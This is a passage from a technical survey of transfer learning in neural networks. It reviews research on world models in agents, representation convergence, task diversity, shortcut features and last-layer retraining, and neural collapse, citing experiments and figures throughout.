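The bounds hold only for agents that are competent at every goal, and real agents are not. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin on every bet achieves at least half the best chance of success, but its choices reveal nothing about the environment. For non-random agents, the paper's version of the theorem needs far fewer goals, because each goal offers only two sequences to choose between.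 The error also shrinks faster, as log n / n.

When the result is extended to agents that cannot see the full state, it depends heavily on the choice of goals. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, but the goals in that case are bets that test only whether the agent knows the odds, since the best strategy after the first action is to move at random. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can act optimally without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes warns that the result might also fail if the agent is penalized for slowness.

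The theorem implies less about transfer than the paper's title suggests. It shows that an algorithm can extract a world model from the agent's behaviour with well-chosen queries. Richens and colleagues state that this does not establish how, or whether, the agent uses such a model to plan. The theorem also does not imply that a linear probe could read the model from any layer.

### Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit few

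Huh and colleagues make the most general of these claims and the least precise. Their idea that fewer representations suit many tasks than few, which they call the multitask scaling hypothesis, implies that training on more tasks pushes different networks towards the same solution. Part of this is simple logic. If S₁ is the set of representations that can solve task 1, S₂ the set for task 2, and so on, then

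S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S_N ⊆ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S_M for M < N.

A new task can remove candidate representations but never add any. Some tasks remove none, such as the tenth question about shape in the table above. The speculative part of the hypothesis is that the surviving representations model the reality behind the data, and that networks find them.

Huh and colleagues argue that several common objectives each contain many tasks, so the hypothesis can apply to a network even when it is trained with a single loss. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent related items similarly, which produces distances between representations that suit many classification problems. Masked autoencoding trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image, and each random mask creates a new problem. They also count next-word prediction as many tasks. They expect simplicity bias to help because it should lead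 large networks to the same simple solution. Shah and colleagues, however, blamed that bias for the neglect of harder features. Both can be right if the training tasks rule out the simple solutions that are wrong.

As evidence, Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on more transfer tasks had more similar representations. They measured similarity as the share of an item's nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. On pictures paired with captions, language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of image models. CLIP, a family of image models trained to match pictures with text, became less similar to language models after fine-tuning on the narrower task of classifying ImageNet images. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) likewise found, in a controlled experiment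 with city coordinates, that training on several tasks made representations more similar.

However, the agreement between image and language models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a lot. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later showed that making networks deeper or wider can inflate similarity scores. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for randomly shuffled items, convergence in the overall geometry largely disappeared, but the agreement about neighbours survived. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on how close they are.

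Similarity between networks' representations is also weak evidence that those representations are general. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on stacked images all relied on the digits and ignored the vehicles, so their representations could match closely and still be useless for recognising trucks. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that systems built for one purpose may do well with shortcuts and need not converge on a model of reality.

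### How far the assumptions hold

All of these results depend on the tasks sharing structure that a small representation can capture. The representation has to be small because even raw pixels would serve for every visual task, but the number of examples a new task needs depends on the size of its head, and the best possible task diversity, 1/r, falls as the representation's dimension r grows. If two tasks have nothing in common, a shared representation must contain the features of both, and learning one does not help with the other.

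Even a great deal of common structure may not be enough. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) proves that when tasks have the same best classifier but different data, no method can in general do as well as a learner that knows in advance how informative each dataset is. Tripuraneni and colleagues avoid this difficulty partly by assuming that all tasks share the same inputs. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) states that without this assumption, training does not constrain the learned features on inputs that no training task contains. For example, a representation learned from photographs of birds in daylight could satisfy every condition on the heads and still be meaningless for photographs taken at night.

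The theorems also describe the best solution to the training tasks, or one close to it. Under the definition of diversity, the loss on a new task can be as large as the loss remaining after training divided by ν. In the twelve-task example, treating the eigenvalue as ν, a remaining loss of 0.02 allows a loss of up to 0.24 on a new task. A network that never learned to represent beaks would have this kind of error, small on average but concentrated in one direction. If the beak is also hard to learn, gradient starvation, described earlier, makes that outcome more likely. Diverse tasks make a feature useful for reducing the training loss, but they don't guarantee that the optimiser will learn it.

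Finally, the new task must depend on directions that the old ones cover. *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (2025) explicitly assumes that the new task's weights lie in the span of the training tasks' weights, and notes that there is no guarantee for a task with "totally unexplored functionalities". Tripuraneni and colleagues need no separate span assumption in the linear case, because a positive smallest eigenvalue means that the heads already span the whole representation. But they still assume that the new task uses the same representation.

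This makes diversity hard to check in advance. The three heads in the second row of the table score 1/3, the highest possible value, for a representation of shape, wings and beak. If a future task depends on the feet, the relevant representation has four directions, and the same three heads score zero. The disentanglement result has the same limit, since it recovers only the coordinates that the questions depend on. So does the proof by Richens and colleagues, which recovers a transition from goals that mention it.

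*From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2025) warns that a representation learned from several tasks may not be expressive enough for another. It proposes building the new model from the learned directions together with some random ones, so that the model can capture something outside the span of the learned directions while still having few adjustable weights. Because the random directions are not aimed at the missing feature, they help less than a training task that needs it. Choosing such a task requires some idea of what future tasks will depend on.

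## Are the missing features absent or only unused?

When a network does not use a feature that new data require, the feature may still be in its representation. The last layer may give it so little weight that other features outweigh it, or the network may encode it in a form that no weighted sum can extract. The feature may instead be absent, because the network never computed it or because training removed it.

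If the problem is only in the last layer, a new linear readout fitted to the frozen features on data without the shortcut should match a network trained on such data from the start. Zhang and Bottou's account predicts that the readout will fall short when it needs a feature that added nothing to performance on the training data. If simplicity bias is the cause, the shortfall should be largest where the neglected feature is much harder to compute than the shortcut. If the training tasks were too similar, the shortfall should affect the features that none of them needed.

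### What training does to each feature

In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one of the three properties, and then fitted linear probes for all three. They fitted the same probes to networks with random weights, which shows what a probe can read before any training.

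Probes can recover a lot of information from an untrained network. They recovered colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. In a second set of images, small copies of one letter were arranged to form a larger letter. Probes on the same layer identified the small letter and the large letter each more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. Training then changed what the probes could recover, depending on how each feature related to the label.

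| Relation of the feature to the label | Probe accuracy compared with an untrained network |
|---|---|
| Target of the training task | Higher, unless already perfect |
| Perfectly predictive, but harder than another perfect feature | Well below the easier feature, and in some layers lower than before training |
| Partly correlated with the target | Unchanged or lower, but slightly higher at 90% agreement |
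| Irrelevant | Lower, but still above chance |

The second row is good evidence that training can make a useful feature less accessible. When shape and colour both predicted every label, AlexNet came to represent colour almost perfectly, while shape became harder to read from some layers than it had been with random weights. The preference for colour over shape, and for shape over texture, matched how easily probes could read these features before training.

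The third row fits Zhang and Bottou's account fairly well. If the target already determines the label, a correlated feature adds nothing, however strong the correlation. The loss of accuracy was about the same across most of the range. Its slight rise at 90% doesn't fit, though such a feature may be useful early in training, before the network has learned the target.

Hermann and Lampinen also trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs. One half of each list held an easy feature and the other half held a hard one, which required computing an exclusive-or. Networks relied more on the easy feature even when it predicted the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature predicted it 90% of the time. Probes could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Nonlinear decoders did little better, so the failure was not just due to the feature being encoded in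 a form that linear probes can't read.

Yet a probe could still recover a single input with about 80% accuracy, even from a half of the list that did not predict the label. But if a decoder recovers each of two inputs 80% of the time, with independent errors, their exclusive-or is correct only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A network can therefore keep much of the information about individual inputs and still lose most of the information about a feature that combines them.

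### The 3- and 9-point gaps

Yang and colleagues find further evidence of lost features using the stacked images of Kirichenko and colleagues. The upper half of each image showed a zero or a one, which matched the label in 99% of the training images. The lower half always matched the label and showed a coat or a dress in one dataset (MNIST-Fashion) and a car or a truck in the other (MNIST-CIFAR). Last-layer retraining reached 94% accuracy on MNIST-Fashion and 81% on MNIST-CIFAR, compared with 97% and 90% for direct training.

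Lost features may not explain all of these 3- and 9-point gaps. Kirichenko and colleagues trained and tested the better network on images whose upper half was black, so it never had to cope with misleading digits, though Yang and colleagues describe it as trained directly on balanced data. The new readout had to cope with those digits, and it learned from only a held-out fifth of the data.

Kirichenko and colleagues also set a lower reference point for the gaps by training another network on the digits alone and then fitting a readout for the lower half to its features. Nothing in that network's training rewarded learning about clothes or vehicles.

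| Lower half of the image | Readout from digits-only network | Readout from network trained at 99% agreement | Network trained on the lower half alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | 94% | 97% |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | 81% | 90% |

By this standard, the smaller gap is the less impressive result. Training on clothes added about 2 of a possible 5 points to what digit features already provided, while training on vehicles added about 20 of a possible 29.

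A third dataset had a zero or a one in the upper half of each image and a seven or a nine in the lower half. The upper digit agreed with the label in every training image, so the network could predict the label from that digit alone. A readout for the lower digits still reached 99%, compared with 92.5% from a network trained only on the upper digits. Evidently, redundancy alone does not make a network drop a feature. With the same perfect agreement, readouts for clothes and vehicles did no better than readouts from digit features, so difficulty seems to matter as well, which is consistent with simplicity bias.

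The shortfall is smaller for pretrained networks. A network trained on birds against plain grey backgrounds reached a worst-group accuracy of 95.5% on images of that kind, only slightly higher than the roughly 94% reached by networks trained on Waterbirds with matching backgrounds. In the controlled comparison by Hill and colleagues, the worst-group accuracy of a refitted last layer had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a fully trained network on Waterbirds and CivilComments. But pretraining had already supplied many of the features in both cases.

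### Later tests of last-layer retraining

Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, designed a dataset in which the labels required some visual distinctions but not others. The network had to classify photographs as automobiles, trucks, cats or dogs, and each photograph was joined to a handwritten digit. One digit always appeared with an automobile or a cat, and another with a truck or a dog. Given the digit, the network only needed to distinguish vehicles from animals, not automobiles from trucks.

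Du then tested the network on free combinations of digits and photographs. When a dog appeared with the digit paired with automobiles and cats, the network classified the dog as a cat 99% of the time.

| Network | Correct class | Correct as vehicle or animal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with digits | 49.2% | 96.8% |
| Same network, last layer refitted | 68.1% | 97.6% |
| Trained on photographs alone | 87.8% | 98.3% |

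The network had learned the distinction that the labels required almost as well as a network trained on photographs alone. Refitting recovered only about half of the ability to tell apart the two classes within each group, which the labels did not require. Among photographs that the refitted network correctly identified as vehicles or animals, it chose the right class within that group 70% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the network trained on photographs alone did so 89% of the time.

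This result partly reconciles the two sides. In most of the benchmarks where refitting works well, the shortcut fails on a few training examples, so learning the intended feature still reduces the loss. In Du's data the digit predicted the label in every training example, so learning to distinguish automobiles from trucks did not reduce the loss any further.

The evidence from medical images is less clear. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) used photographs of skin lesions in which nearly half the benign cases, but none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch stuck to the skin. They pasted patches onto some malignant images to balance the data.

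| Group | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The drop in the first row doesn't necessarily mean that features were missing. The training set had more than seven benign images for every malignant one, while the balanced set had equal numbers, so refitting probably made the classifier more likely to predict "malignant". That doesn't explain why, after refitting, accuracy in both classes was higher for images with a patch than for those without. The classifier may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, but whether or not it did, it still used patches.

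Le and colleagues also found that some individual features that kept a large weight responded to the lesion when it appeared alone, but to the patch instead when one was present. A last layer can only keep or drop such a feature as a whole. They didn't train a network directly on balanced lesions, so their results don't show how much this mixing of lesion and patch reduced accuracy.

An earlier layer may still have a feature that the last layer lacks. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, collected the features of every layer, kept the most useful ones and fitted a balanced readout to them. Compared with refitting the last layer alone, this method had higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA (88.6% versus 86.0%) and on a medical dataset (69.7% versus 67.3%, a difference within the variation between runs), but lower accuracy on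 Waterbirds (90.9% versus 92.8%). Most of the selected features came from the later layers, so the earlier layers did not hold many useful features that the last one lacked.

The position of a feature within a layer can matter more. The small module that Chew and Wang put in place of averaging raised the vehicle's share of influence on the output to 95.2%. In a network trained with uninformative digits, the share was 95.6%, so the repair was nearly complete. Adding an extra layer after the averaging gave only 83.0%, barely more than the 81.6% from refitting the last layer. A more flexible classifier on the final features would therefore have suggested, wrongly, that the network had lost the information. (The measure is influence rather than accuracy, so it doesn't prove that the network recognised vehicles equally well.)

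### Whether fine-tuning restores a lost feature

Fine-tuning every layer can, in principle, let a network rebuild any feature from the pixels, given enough labels. Hermann and Lampinen cite work in which networks trained from random weights did nearly as well on a new task as networks pretrained on ImageNet, so good results after fine-tuning do not show that a feature survived pretraining.

Bad results after fine-tuning don't show that a feature was missing, because fine-tuning can damage features that were there. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) that fine-tuning could beat a new linear readout on data like the new training set and still do worse after a distribution shift. Hameed and colleagues trace the problem to the new last layer, which starts with random weights. The gradient that reaches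 the features is the error multiplied by those weights, so the first updates are large and push the features in arbitrary directions. The remedy is to fit the last layer first, with the rest frozen, and then train the whole network.

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) study when fine-tuning keeps old features and when it learns new ones. They use a very simple network in which each input is a feature, and each feature's coefficient β is the product of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight. After pretraining, they reset the second layer and train both layers on a new task. When many sets of coefficients fit the new data equally well, training selects the set with the smallest penalty, and the penalty depends on the sizes of the initial weights.

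| Regime | Penalty on the new coefficients | Effect on a feature that pretraining barely used |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Σ β_new² / \|β_old\| | Very costly to use |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Σ β_new² | No special cost, but no benefit from old features |
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Σ \|β_new\| | No special cost, and a preference for few features |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Between these extremes | Some extra cost, and some preference for few features |

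"Lazy" means training hardly changes the representation, and "rich" means training learns new features. In the first row, a feature with an old coefficient of 0.01 is penalized 100 times as heavily as one with an old coefficient of 1, so if the new data are scarce, training will fit them with old features where it can. Anguita and colleagues prove that no choice of initial weights gives both the strongest reuse of old features and the strongest preference for using only a few features.

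Yang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can't restore lost features because it is nearly linear, which assumes a lazy regime. Whether this assumption holds depends partly on choices made before pretraining. Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet on 98 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it to separate the other two, repeating this for fifty random splits. Smaller initial weights in the early layers, which the theory associates with a richer regime, improved accuracy on new images, while larger initial weights throughout the network reduced it. The experiment did not control which features the tasks shared, so it supports the theory only in general terms.

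Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, put a price on each missing feature. They use a similar network but keep the pretrained coefficients as the starting point. Suppose that the new task depends on s of d possible features, and that pretraining missed m of those or gave them the wrong sign. Suppose also that it left f irrelevant features in use. Without noise, fine-tuning recovers the right coefficients with high probability once the number of examples exceeds a constant times

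s + f + m·log d,

leaving out a small term for the confidence level. With a million possible features, of which the task needs 50, and no irrelevant ones, this comes to about 119 if five are missing and 741 if all are. Restoring a feature is therefore possible but costs about 15 times as much as reusing one. These figures are sufficient amounts of data in units of an unknown constant, so only their ratio means much.

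The same theory suggests that fine-tuning is better at adding features than at removing shortcuts. To a first approximation, fine-tuning does not penalize an inherited feature, relevant or not, as long as its coefficient keeps its old sign. Declèves and colleagues show that, with noisy data, stopping at the right moment recovers every relevant feature before any new irrelevant one appears, but irrelevant features from pretraining may remain. A small explicit penalty on inherited features can remove the irrelevant ones.

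In both theories, a missing feature is an input with a coefficient at or near zero. A deep network may have to build the feature over several layers, which is probably harder, so the ratio of about 15 is unlikely to apply to image networks.

### An experiment to separate the three cases

Stacked images suit this purpose because the experimenter controls both halves. One would train a network on images in which the digit nearly always agrees with the label, and a reference network on equally many images in which the digit is uninformative. Both would see the digits, unlike the yardstick behind the 3- and 9-point gaps. The remaining steps would use the same balanced examples for both networks:

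1. Fit a linear probe for the vehicle to the last layer of each frozen network.
2. Fit a small nonlinear decoder to the last layer and to earlier layers, including the one before averaging.
3. Repeat both steps on an untrained network and on a network trained only on digits.
4. Fine-tune the first network with increasing numbers of labels, and train a new one from random weights with the same labels.

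| State of the vehicle feature | Linear probe on last layer | Small nonlinear decoder | Labels needed for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outweighed | Matches the reference network | Adds little | Few |
| Present but hard to read linearly | Falls short | Matches the reference network at some layer | Fewer than training from scratch |
| Absent | Falls short | No better than on the control networks | About as many as training from scratch |

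The third step needs control networks because the pixels contain all the information about the vehicle, so a flexible enough decoder would find it in almost any network. Probing at intervals during training would also show why a feature is absent. If probe accuracy for the vehicle rises and later falls, training removed the feature. If it never rises, the feature never formed, as would happen under gradient starvation.

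The existing studies cover only parts of this design. Du refitted only the last layer, so the distinction between automobiles and trucks may have survived in the layers before the averaging step, as vehicle features did in the networks of Chew and Wang. Hermann and Lampinen tried nonlinear decoders on the exclusive-or feature, but only on the last hidden layer of a small network trained on 256 examples.

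## Does the collapse of features within classes harm transfer?

Late in a classifier's training, different examples of a class often come to have nearly the same representation, a process called neural collapse. If all waterbirds had exactly the same representation, no probe could tell those with dark wings from those with pale wings, so collapse seems to be a direct way for training to remove features. Yet some researchers think it explains why transfer works so well. The two sides often measure collapse on different classes, and they train their networks on very different numbers of classes.

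### What collapses

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of network on seven image datasets. They continued training after the networks classified practically every training image correctly, while the loss was still falling. In this phase, the features just before the final layer tended towards four properties:

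1. All training examples of a class move to the mean of that class.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread out as evenly as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), so two classes lie in opposite directions and ten lie about 96° apart.
3. The final layer's weights for each class point in the direction of that class's mean.
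4. The network picks the class whose mean is nearest.

The loss of information comes from the first property. Let Σ_W be the covariance of the features around their class means, and Σ_B the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, a review of the subject, gives the usual measure as

NC1 = (1/C) · tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and † denotes an inverse restricted to the directions in which the class means differ. NC1 compares the spread within classes with the spread between them, and it approaches zero as the classes collapse.

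A fully collapsed representation maps every input to one of K points, one for each training class. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) considers a network that sorts ten kinds of image into two classes, animals and objects. If its features collapse fully, a new classifier trained on them has to give all five kinds of animal the same answer, and likewise all five kinds of object, so it can get at most 20% right on the original ten kinds. In general, if the K training classes are made up of m equally common finer classes, the limit is K/m.

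Real networks seldom reach this limit. On Hui and colleagues' five datasets, the spread within classes often became tiny on training images but never on test images. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites measurements in which the variance within classes was about 0.0001 times the variance between classes on MNIST, but exceeded it on a subset of ImageNet. Hill and colleagues also saw no strong sign of collapse on Waterbirds and similar benchmarks. So the practical question is whether partial collapse harms transfer.

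### Evidence that collapse harms transfer

In *CrossTransformers*, Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020) use the term "supervision collapse" for the loss of any information that the training task doesn't require. They studied Prototypical Nets, which assign an image to the class with the nearest mean representation. After training on 712 ImageNet classes, these networks correctly classify about 50% of images from other ImageNet classes, given a few labelled examples of each class. Chance is about 5%, and an equivalent classifier trained on those other classes gets about 84%.

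Doersch and colleagues took images from unseen classes and looked up their nine nearest neighbours in the representation. Only 5% of the neighbours belonged to the same class as the image. Many came from a single wrong training class. A knot was matched with Gila monsters, and a screw with buckeyes, a kind of nut. The buckeye pictures included single nuts and a whole pile, so the network had apparently grouped them by label more than by appearance. *LAVA* (Nassar, Hayat and colleagues, 2022) shows similar mismatches for clip art. In one example, the network found the right kind of object but did not account for the query being a drawing.

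Nearest neighbours show which features dominate the distances between images, but other features may still be present, and a probe could give them more weight. Results on aircraft suggest that much of this information survives somewhere in the network. ImageNet puts all commercial airplanes in one class, so training on its labels doesn't require a network to distinguish types of airliner, and Prototypical Nets scored only 51.6% on a dataset of aircraft types. When Doersch and colleagues compared images part by part instead of as wholes, accuracy rose to 79.7% with the same training labels.

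The labels therefore did not force the network to discard what distinguishes one aircraft from another. However, Doersch and colleagues trained the whole network with the new comparison, so it may also have learned different features. They also tried to counter collapse directly by making every image its own class in half of the training exercises and training the network to recognise altered copies of it. This added only 2.4 points on aircraft when combined with the part-by-part comparison, and it lowered accuracy on birds by 2 points.

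Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, provide stronger evidence, because they measured both collapse and transfer. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight networks for each. Their measure of class separation is

R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall),

where the distance between two representations is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. R² is 0 if images of the same class are no closer together than other images, and 1 if each class has collapsed to a single direction. The table shows five of the nine losses. Softmax is the standard one, and the last three columns are for CIFAR-100 and a dataset of car models.

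| Training loss | ImageNet | Class separation | CIFAR-100, probe | Cars, probe | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0% | 0.349 | 76.9% | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.427 | 75.7% | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| Softmax with a penalty on large outputs | 77.7% | 0.601 | 72.3% | 48.3% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 71.3% | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 56.3% | 15.3% | 91.4% |

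All eight alternatives separated the classes more than softmax did, and all but squared error were significantly more accurate on ImageNet. Losses that separated the classes more tended to have lower average probe accuracy on eight other datasets (rank correlation −0.93).

Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature of cosine softmax, which avoids the other differences between the losses. As the temperature rose from 0.04 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 77.6%, while class separation rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and probe accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. The architecture, the images and the 1,000 classes were the same throughout, which makes this the best evidence that stronger collapse goes with less transferable features.

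Collapse within classes does harm only when the task changes. When Kornblith and colleagues refitted the final layer for the original ImageNet classes, using 40,000 held-out images, the more collapsed features did better. On a dataset of pets, where 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes, features with slightly more class separation than softmax produces did best. The choice of loss also mattered much less under distribution shift, where the classes stay the same, than on new tasks. Kornblith and colleagues describe the collapsed features as overfitted to the training classes, not to the training images.

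Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the difference (last column of the table). Networks trained with different losses had similar representations in all but roughly the last third of their layers, which are also the layers fine-tuning changes most. With enough labels, fine-tuning could therefore easily recover or relearn the car features missing from the squared-error network's last layer.

Hui and colleagues, however, found harm even after fine-tuning. They trained one network to tell odd digits from even ones and another to tell animals from objects in CIFAR-10. They saved copies of each network at different stages of training and fine-tuned them to recognise individual digits or CIFAR-10 classes. The more collapsed the copy, the lower its accuracy on the new task. The result may differ from Kornblith's because each network had only two classes to learn, or because fine-tuning used less data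 (only 500 new labelled images for the digit network). Collapse may also have spread to earlier layers. In a preliminary test with a small network, the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the others followed to a lesser degree. But the more collapsed copies had also trained for longer, so collapse may not have caused their lower accuracy.

Less collapse isn't always better, either. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) studies a training method that pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images apart. Probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 was lowest for representations with no variance within classes and highest for those with a moderate amount.

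### Collapse that extends to new classes

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse explains why a classifier's features often work for new classes with only a few labelled examples. For classes i and j with mean representations μᵢ and μⱼ, they measure collapse by

V = (Varᵢ + Varⱼ) / (2‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²),

where Varᵢ is the average squared distance between the features of class i and their mean. A small V means that the two classes form tight, well-separated clusters.

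They start from a network with a small V on its training images. With enough images per class, V should also be small on new images of the same classes. They then treat each class as if it were a single data point. If the training classes and the new classes are random draws from the same distribution of classes, then V should be small for the new classes as well, as long as there were many training classes. Finally, tight clusters are easy to classify. With k new classes and n labelled examples of each, assigning every image to the nearest class mean has an expected error of at most

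16(k − 1) · V · (1 + 1/n).

For five classes with five examples each, the bound is 76.8V, so it guarantees better accuracy than guessing only if V is below about 0.01. Galanti and colleagues derive tighter bounds for features with a symmetric or Gaussian distribution.

The step from old classes to new ones also assumes that the network keeps the means of any two possible classes some minimum distance apart. That excludes the harmful case, in which the network maps two new classes to the same point. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this distance. The requirement that new classes come from the same distribution as the old ones is reasonable for a network that has learned 60 random kinds of object and is then given a few more, but it does not fit the aircraft test, where the new classes all lie inside one old class.

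In their experiments, Galanti and colleagues trained networks on between 5 and 60 randomly chosen classes and then tested the frozen features on new classes from the same datasets. The networks trained on more classes had:

- less collapse on the training classes, which were harder to learn
- more collapse on the new classes
- higher accuracy on the new classes with few labels

So good transfer went with collapse on the new classes, while collapse on the training classes went with worse transfer, as Kornblith and colleagues also found. The last part of training may also have done some harm. With a falling learning rate, choosing an earlier version of the network by its accuracy on the training classes improved accuracy on new ImageNet classes from 72.4% to 74.7%, with five labels per class.

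Other research on learning from a few labels has produced mixed results. Kornblith and colleagues cite one study in which increasing class separation improved accuracy on new classes, and another in which changing the loss reduced separation and improved accuracy.

### How the number of classes changes the effect

Each class acts as a further prediction target, because it pushes the network to separate some examples that it could otherwise merge. If a network collapses completely and a later task has 100 equally common classes, each contained in one of the training classes, the K/m limit on accuracy is 2% with two training classes, 20% with 20 and 50% with 50. Complete collapse would therefore do less harm to a network trained on more classes. Similarly, weight decay reduced transfer far more for Zhang and Bottou's ten-category network than for their 100-category one.

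As with task diversity, extra classes help only if they separate examples that the later task needs to separate. Splitting airliners into types would help with the aircraft test, but adding more dog breeds probably would not. If a bird network learned 200 species instead of two types, even complete collapse would leave 200 points. A probe could use them to predict any property that is fixed for each species. But if half the birds of every species had dark wings, a probe for wing colour would still score 50%.

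The number of classes therefore explains part of the dispute. Hui and colleagues trained on two classes and tested on finer distinctions within them, where collapse should do the most damage. Galanti and colleagues trained on up to 60 classes and tested on other classes of the same kind, where a representation that groups images by object is close to what the new task needs. But the number of classes can't explain all of it, because Kornblith and colleagues found a large effect with 1,000 classes. They suggest that still larger datasets with richer labels might reduce the conflict between accuracy on the training task and transfer.

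In the experiments of Galanti and colleagues, the models trained on more classes also showed less collapse on those classes and were presumably trained on more images. Any of these three differences could have improved transfer.

### Controlling collapse layer by layer

Collapse also has a benefit, because tight clusters make it easier to notice when an image belongs to no known class. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) tried to get this benefit without losing transfer by using separate layers for detection and transfer. The encoder, which is the main part of their network, is trained with a penalty that pushes each representation away from its nearest neighbour. The projector, which consists of two further layers, has fixed weights that encourage collapse. Harun and colleagues trained three architectures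 on 100 ImageNet classes and fitted probes for eight other datasets. Each cell of the table gives NC1, where lower means more collapsed, followed by the average transfer error.

| Architecture | Ordinary network | Encoder | Projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 0.766, 49.5% | 2.175, 41.9% | 0.393, 66.4% |
| ResNet18 | 1.110, 49.4% | 1.762, 47.7% | 0.341, 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | 2.467, 52.7% | 5.769, 52.6% | 2.748, 63.5% |

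In VGG17, the error was 41.9% with features from the encoder and 66.4% with features from the more collapsed projector. This gap exaggerates the effect of collapse, because the projector comes later in the network and Harun and colleagues designed it to impede transfer. Comparing the encoder with an ordinary network is fairer. The encoder's gain over an ordinary network was 7.7 points for VGG17, 1.7 for ResNet18 and almost nothing for ViT-Tiny, a small transformer.

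Collapse alone doesn't explain all of the results. The ViT-Tiny projector was slightly less collapsed than the ordinary ViT-Tiny, yet its error was 11 points higher. Harun and colleagues had also replaced batch normalisation, a common step that rescales features using the other images in the batch. When they put it back in VGG17, the encoder was less collapsed than the ordinary network (NC1 of 1.401) but transferred slightly worse (52.0% error). The change of normalisation may therefore account for much of the gain, whether or not it works by reducing collapse. It would also explain why the transformer gained so little, since transformers normally don't use batch normalisation.

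### Collapse in some directions only

Measures of collapse may predict transfer imperfectly because they combine different kinds of variation. For a given task, variation matters most along the line between the class means. A network could cluster waterbirds tightly along the axis that separates them from landbirds but spread them out by wing colour along another axis. NC1 would not reflect this spread because it only measures variation in directions where the class means differ.

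Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, study this pattern in networks trained without labels. Let u be the direction from the mean of class i to the mean of class j, d the distance between the means, and Σᵢ the covariance of the features of class i. Their measure is

Ṽ = uᵀΣᵢu / d²,

the variance along the line between the means divided by the squared distance. With unlimited labelled examples, the chance of mistaking class i for class j under the nearest-mean rule is at most 4Ṽ.

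If the standard deviation along this line is a tenth of the distance between the means, then Ṽ = 0.01 and the error is at most 4%. Adding 100 perpendicular directions with the same variance makes the total variance within each class about equal to the squared distance between the means, so by the measure of Galanti and colleagues the classes have hardly collapsed. The 4% limit doesn't change, but the extra variation makes the class means harder to estimate from a few examples. For two such classes, the full bound is about 11% with 500 labelled examples of each and 40% with 100.

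Luthra and colleagues trained networks with four self-supervised methods and found that Ṽ fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.125, while the total variance within classes, relative to the distance between them, fell only modestly. They also proved that if two balanced labellings are independent and Ṽ is small, the axes that separate their classes must be nearly perpendicular. For two yes-or-no labellings with equally distant means and Ṽ = 0.01, the axes must be at least 78° apart. In networks trained on artificial images, the axes for colour, background, shape and size did become nearly perpendicular.

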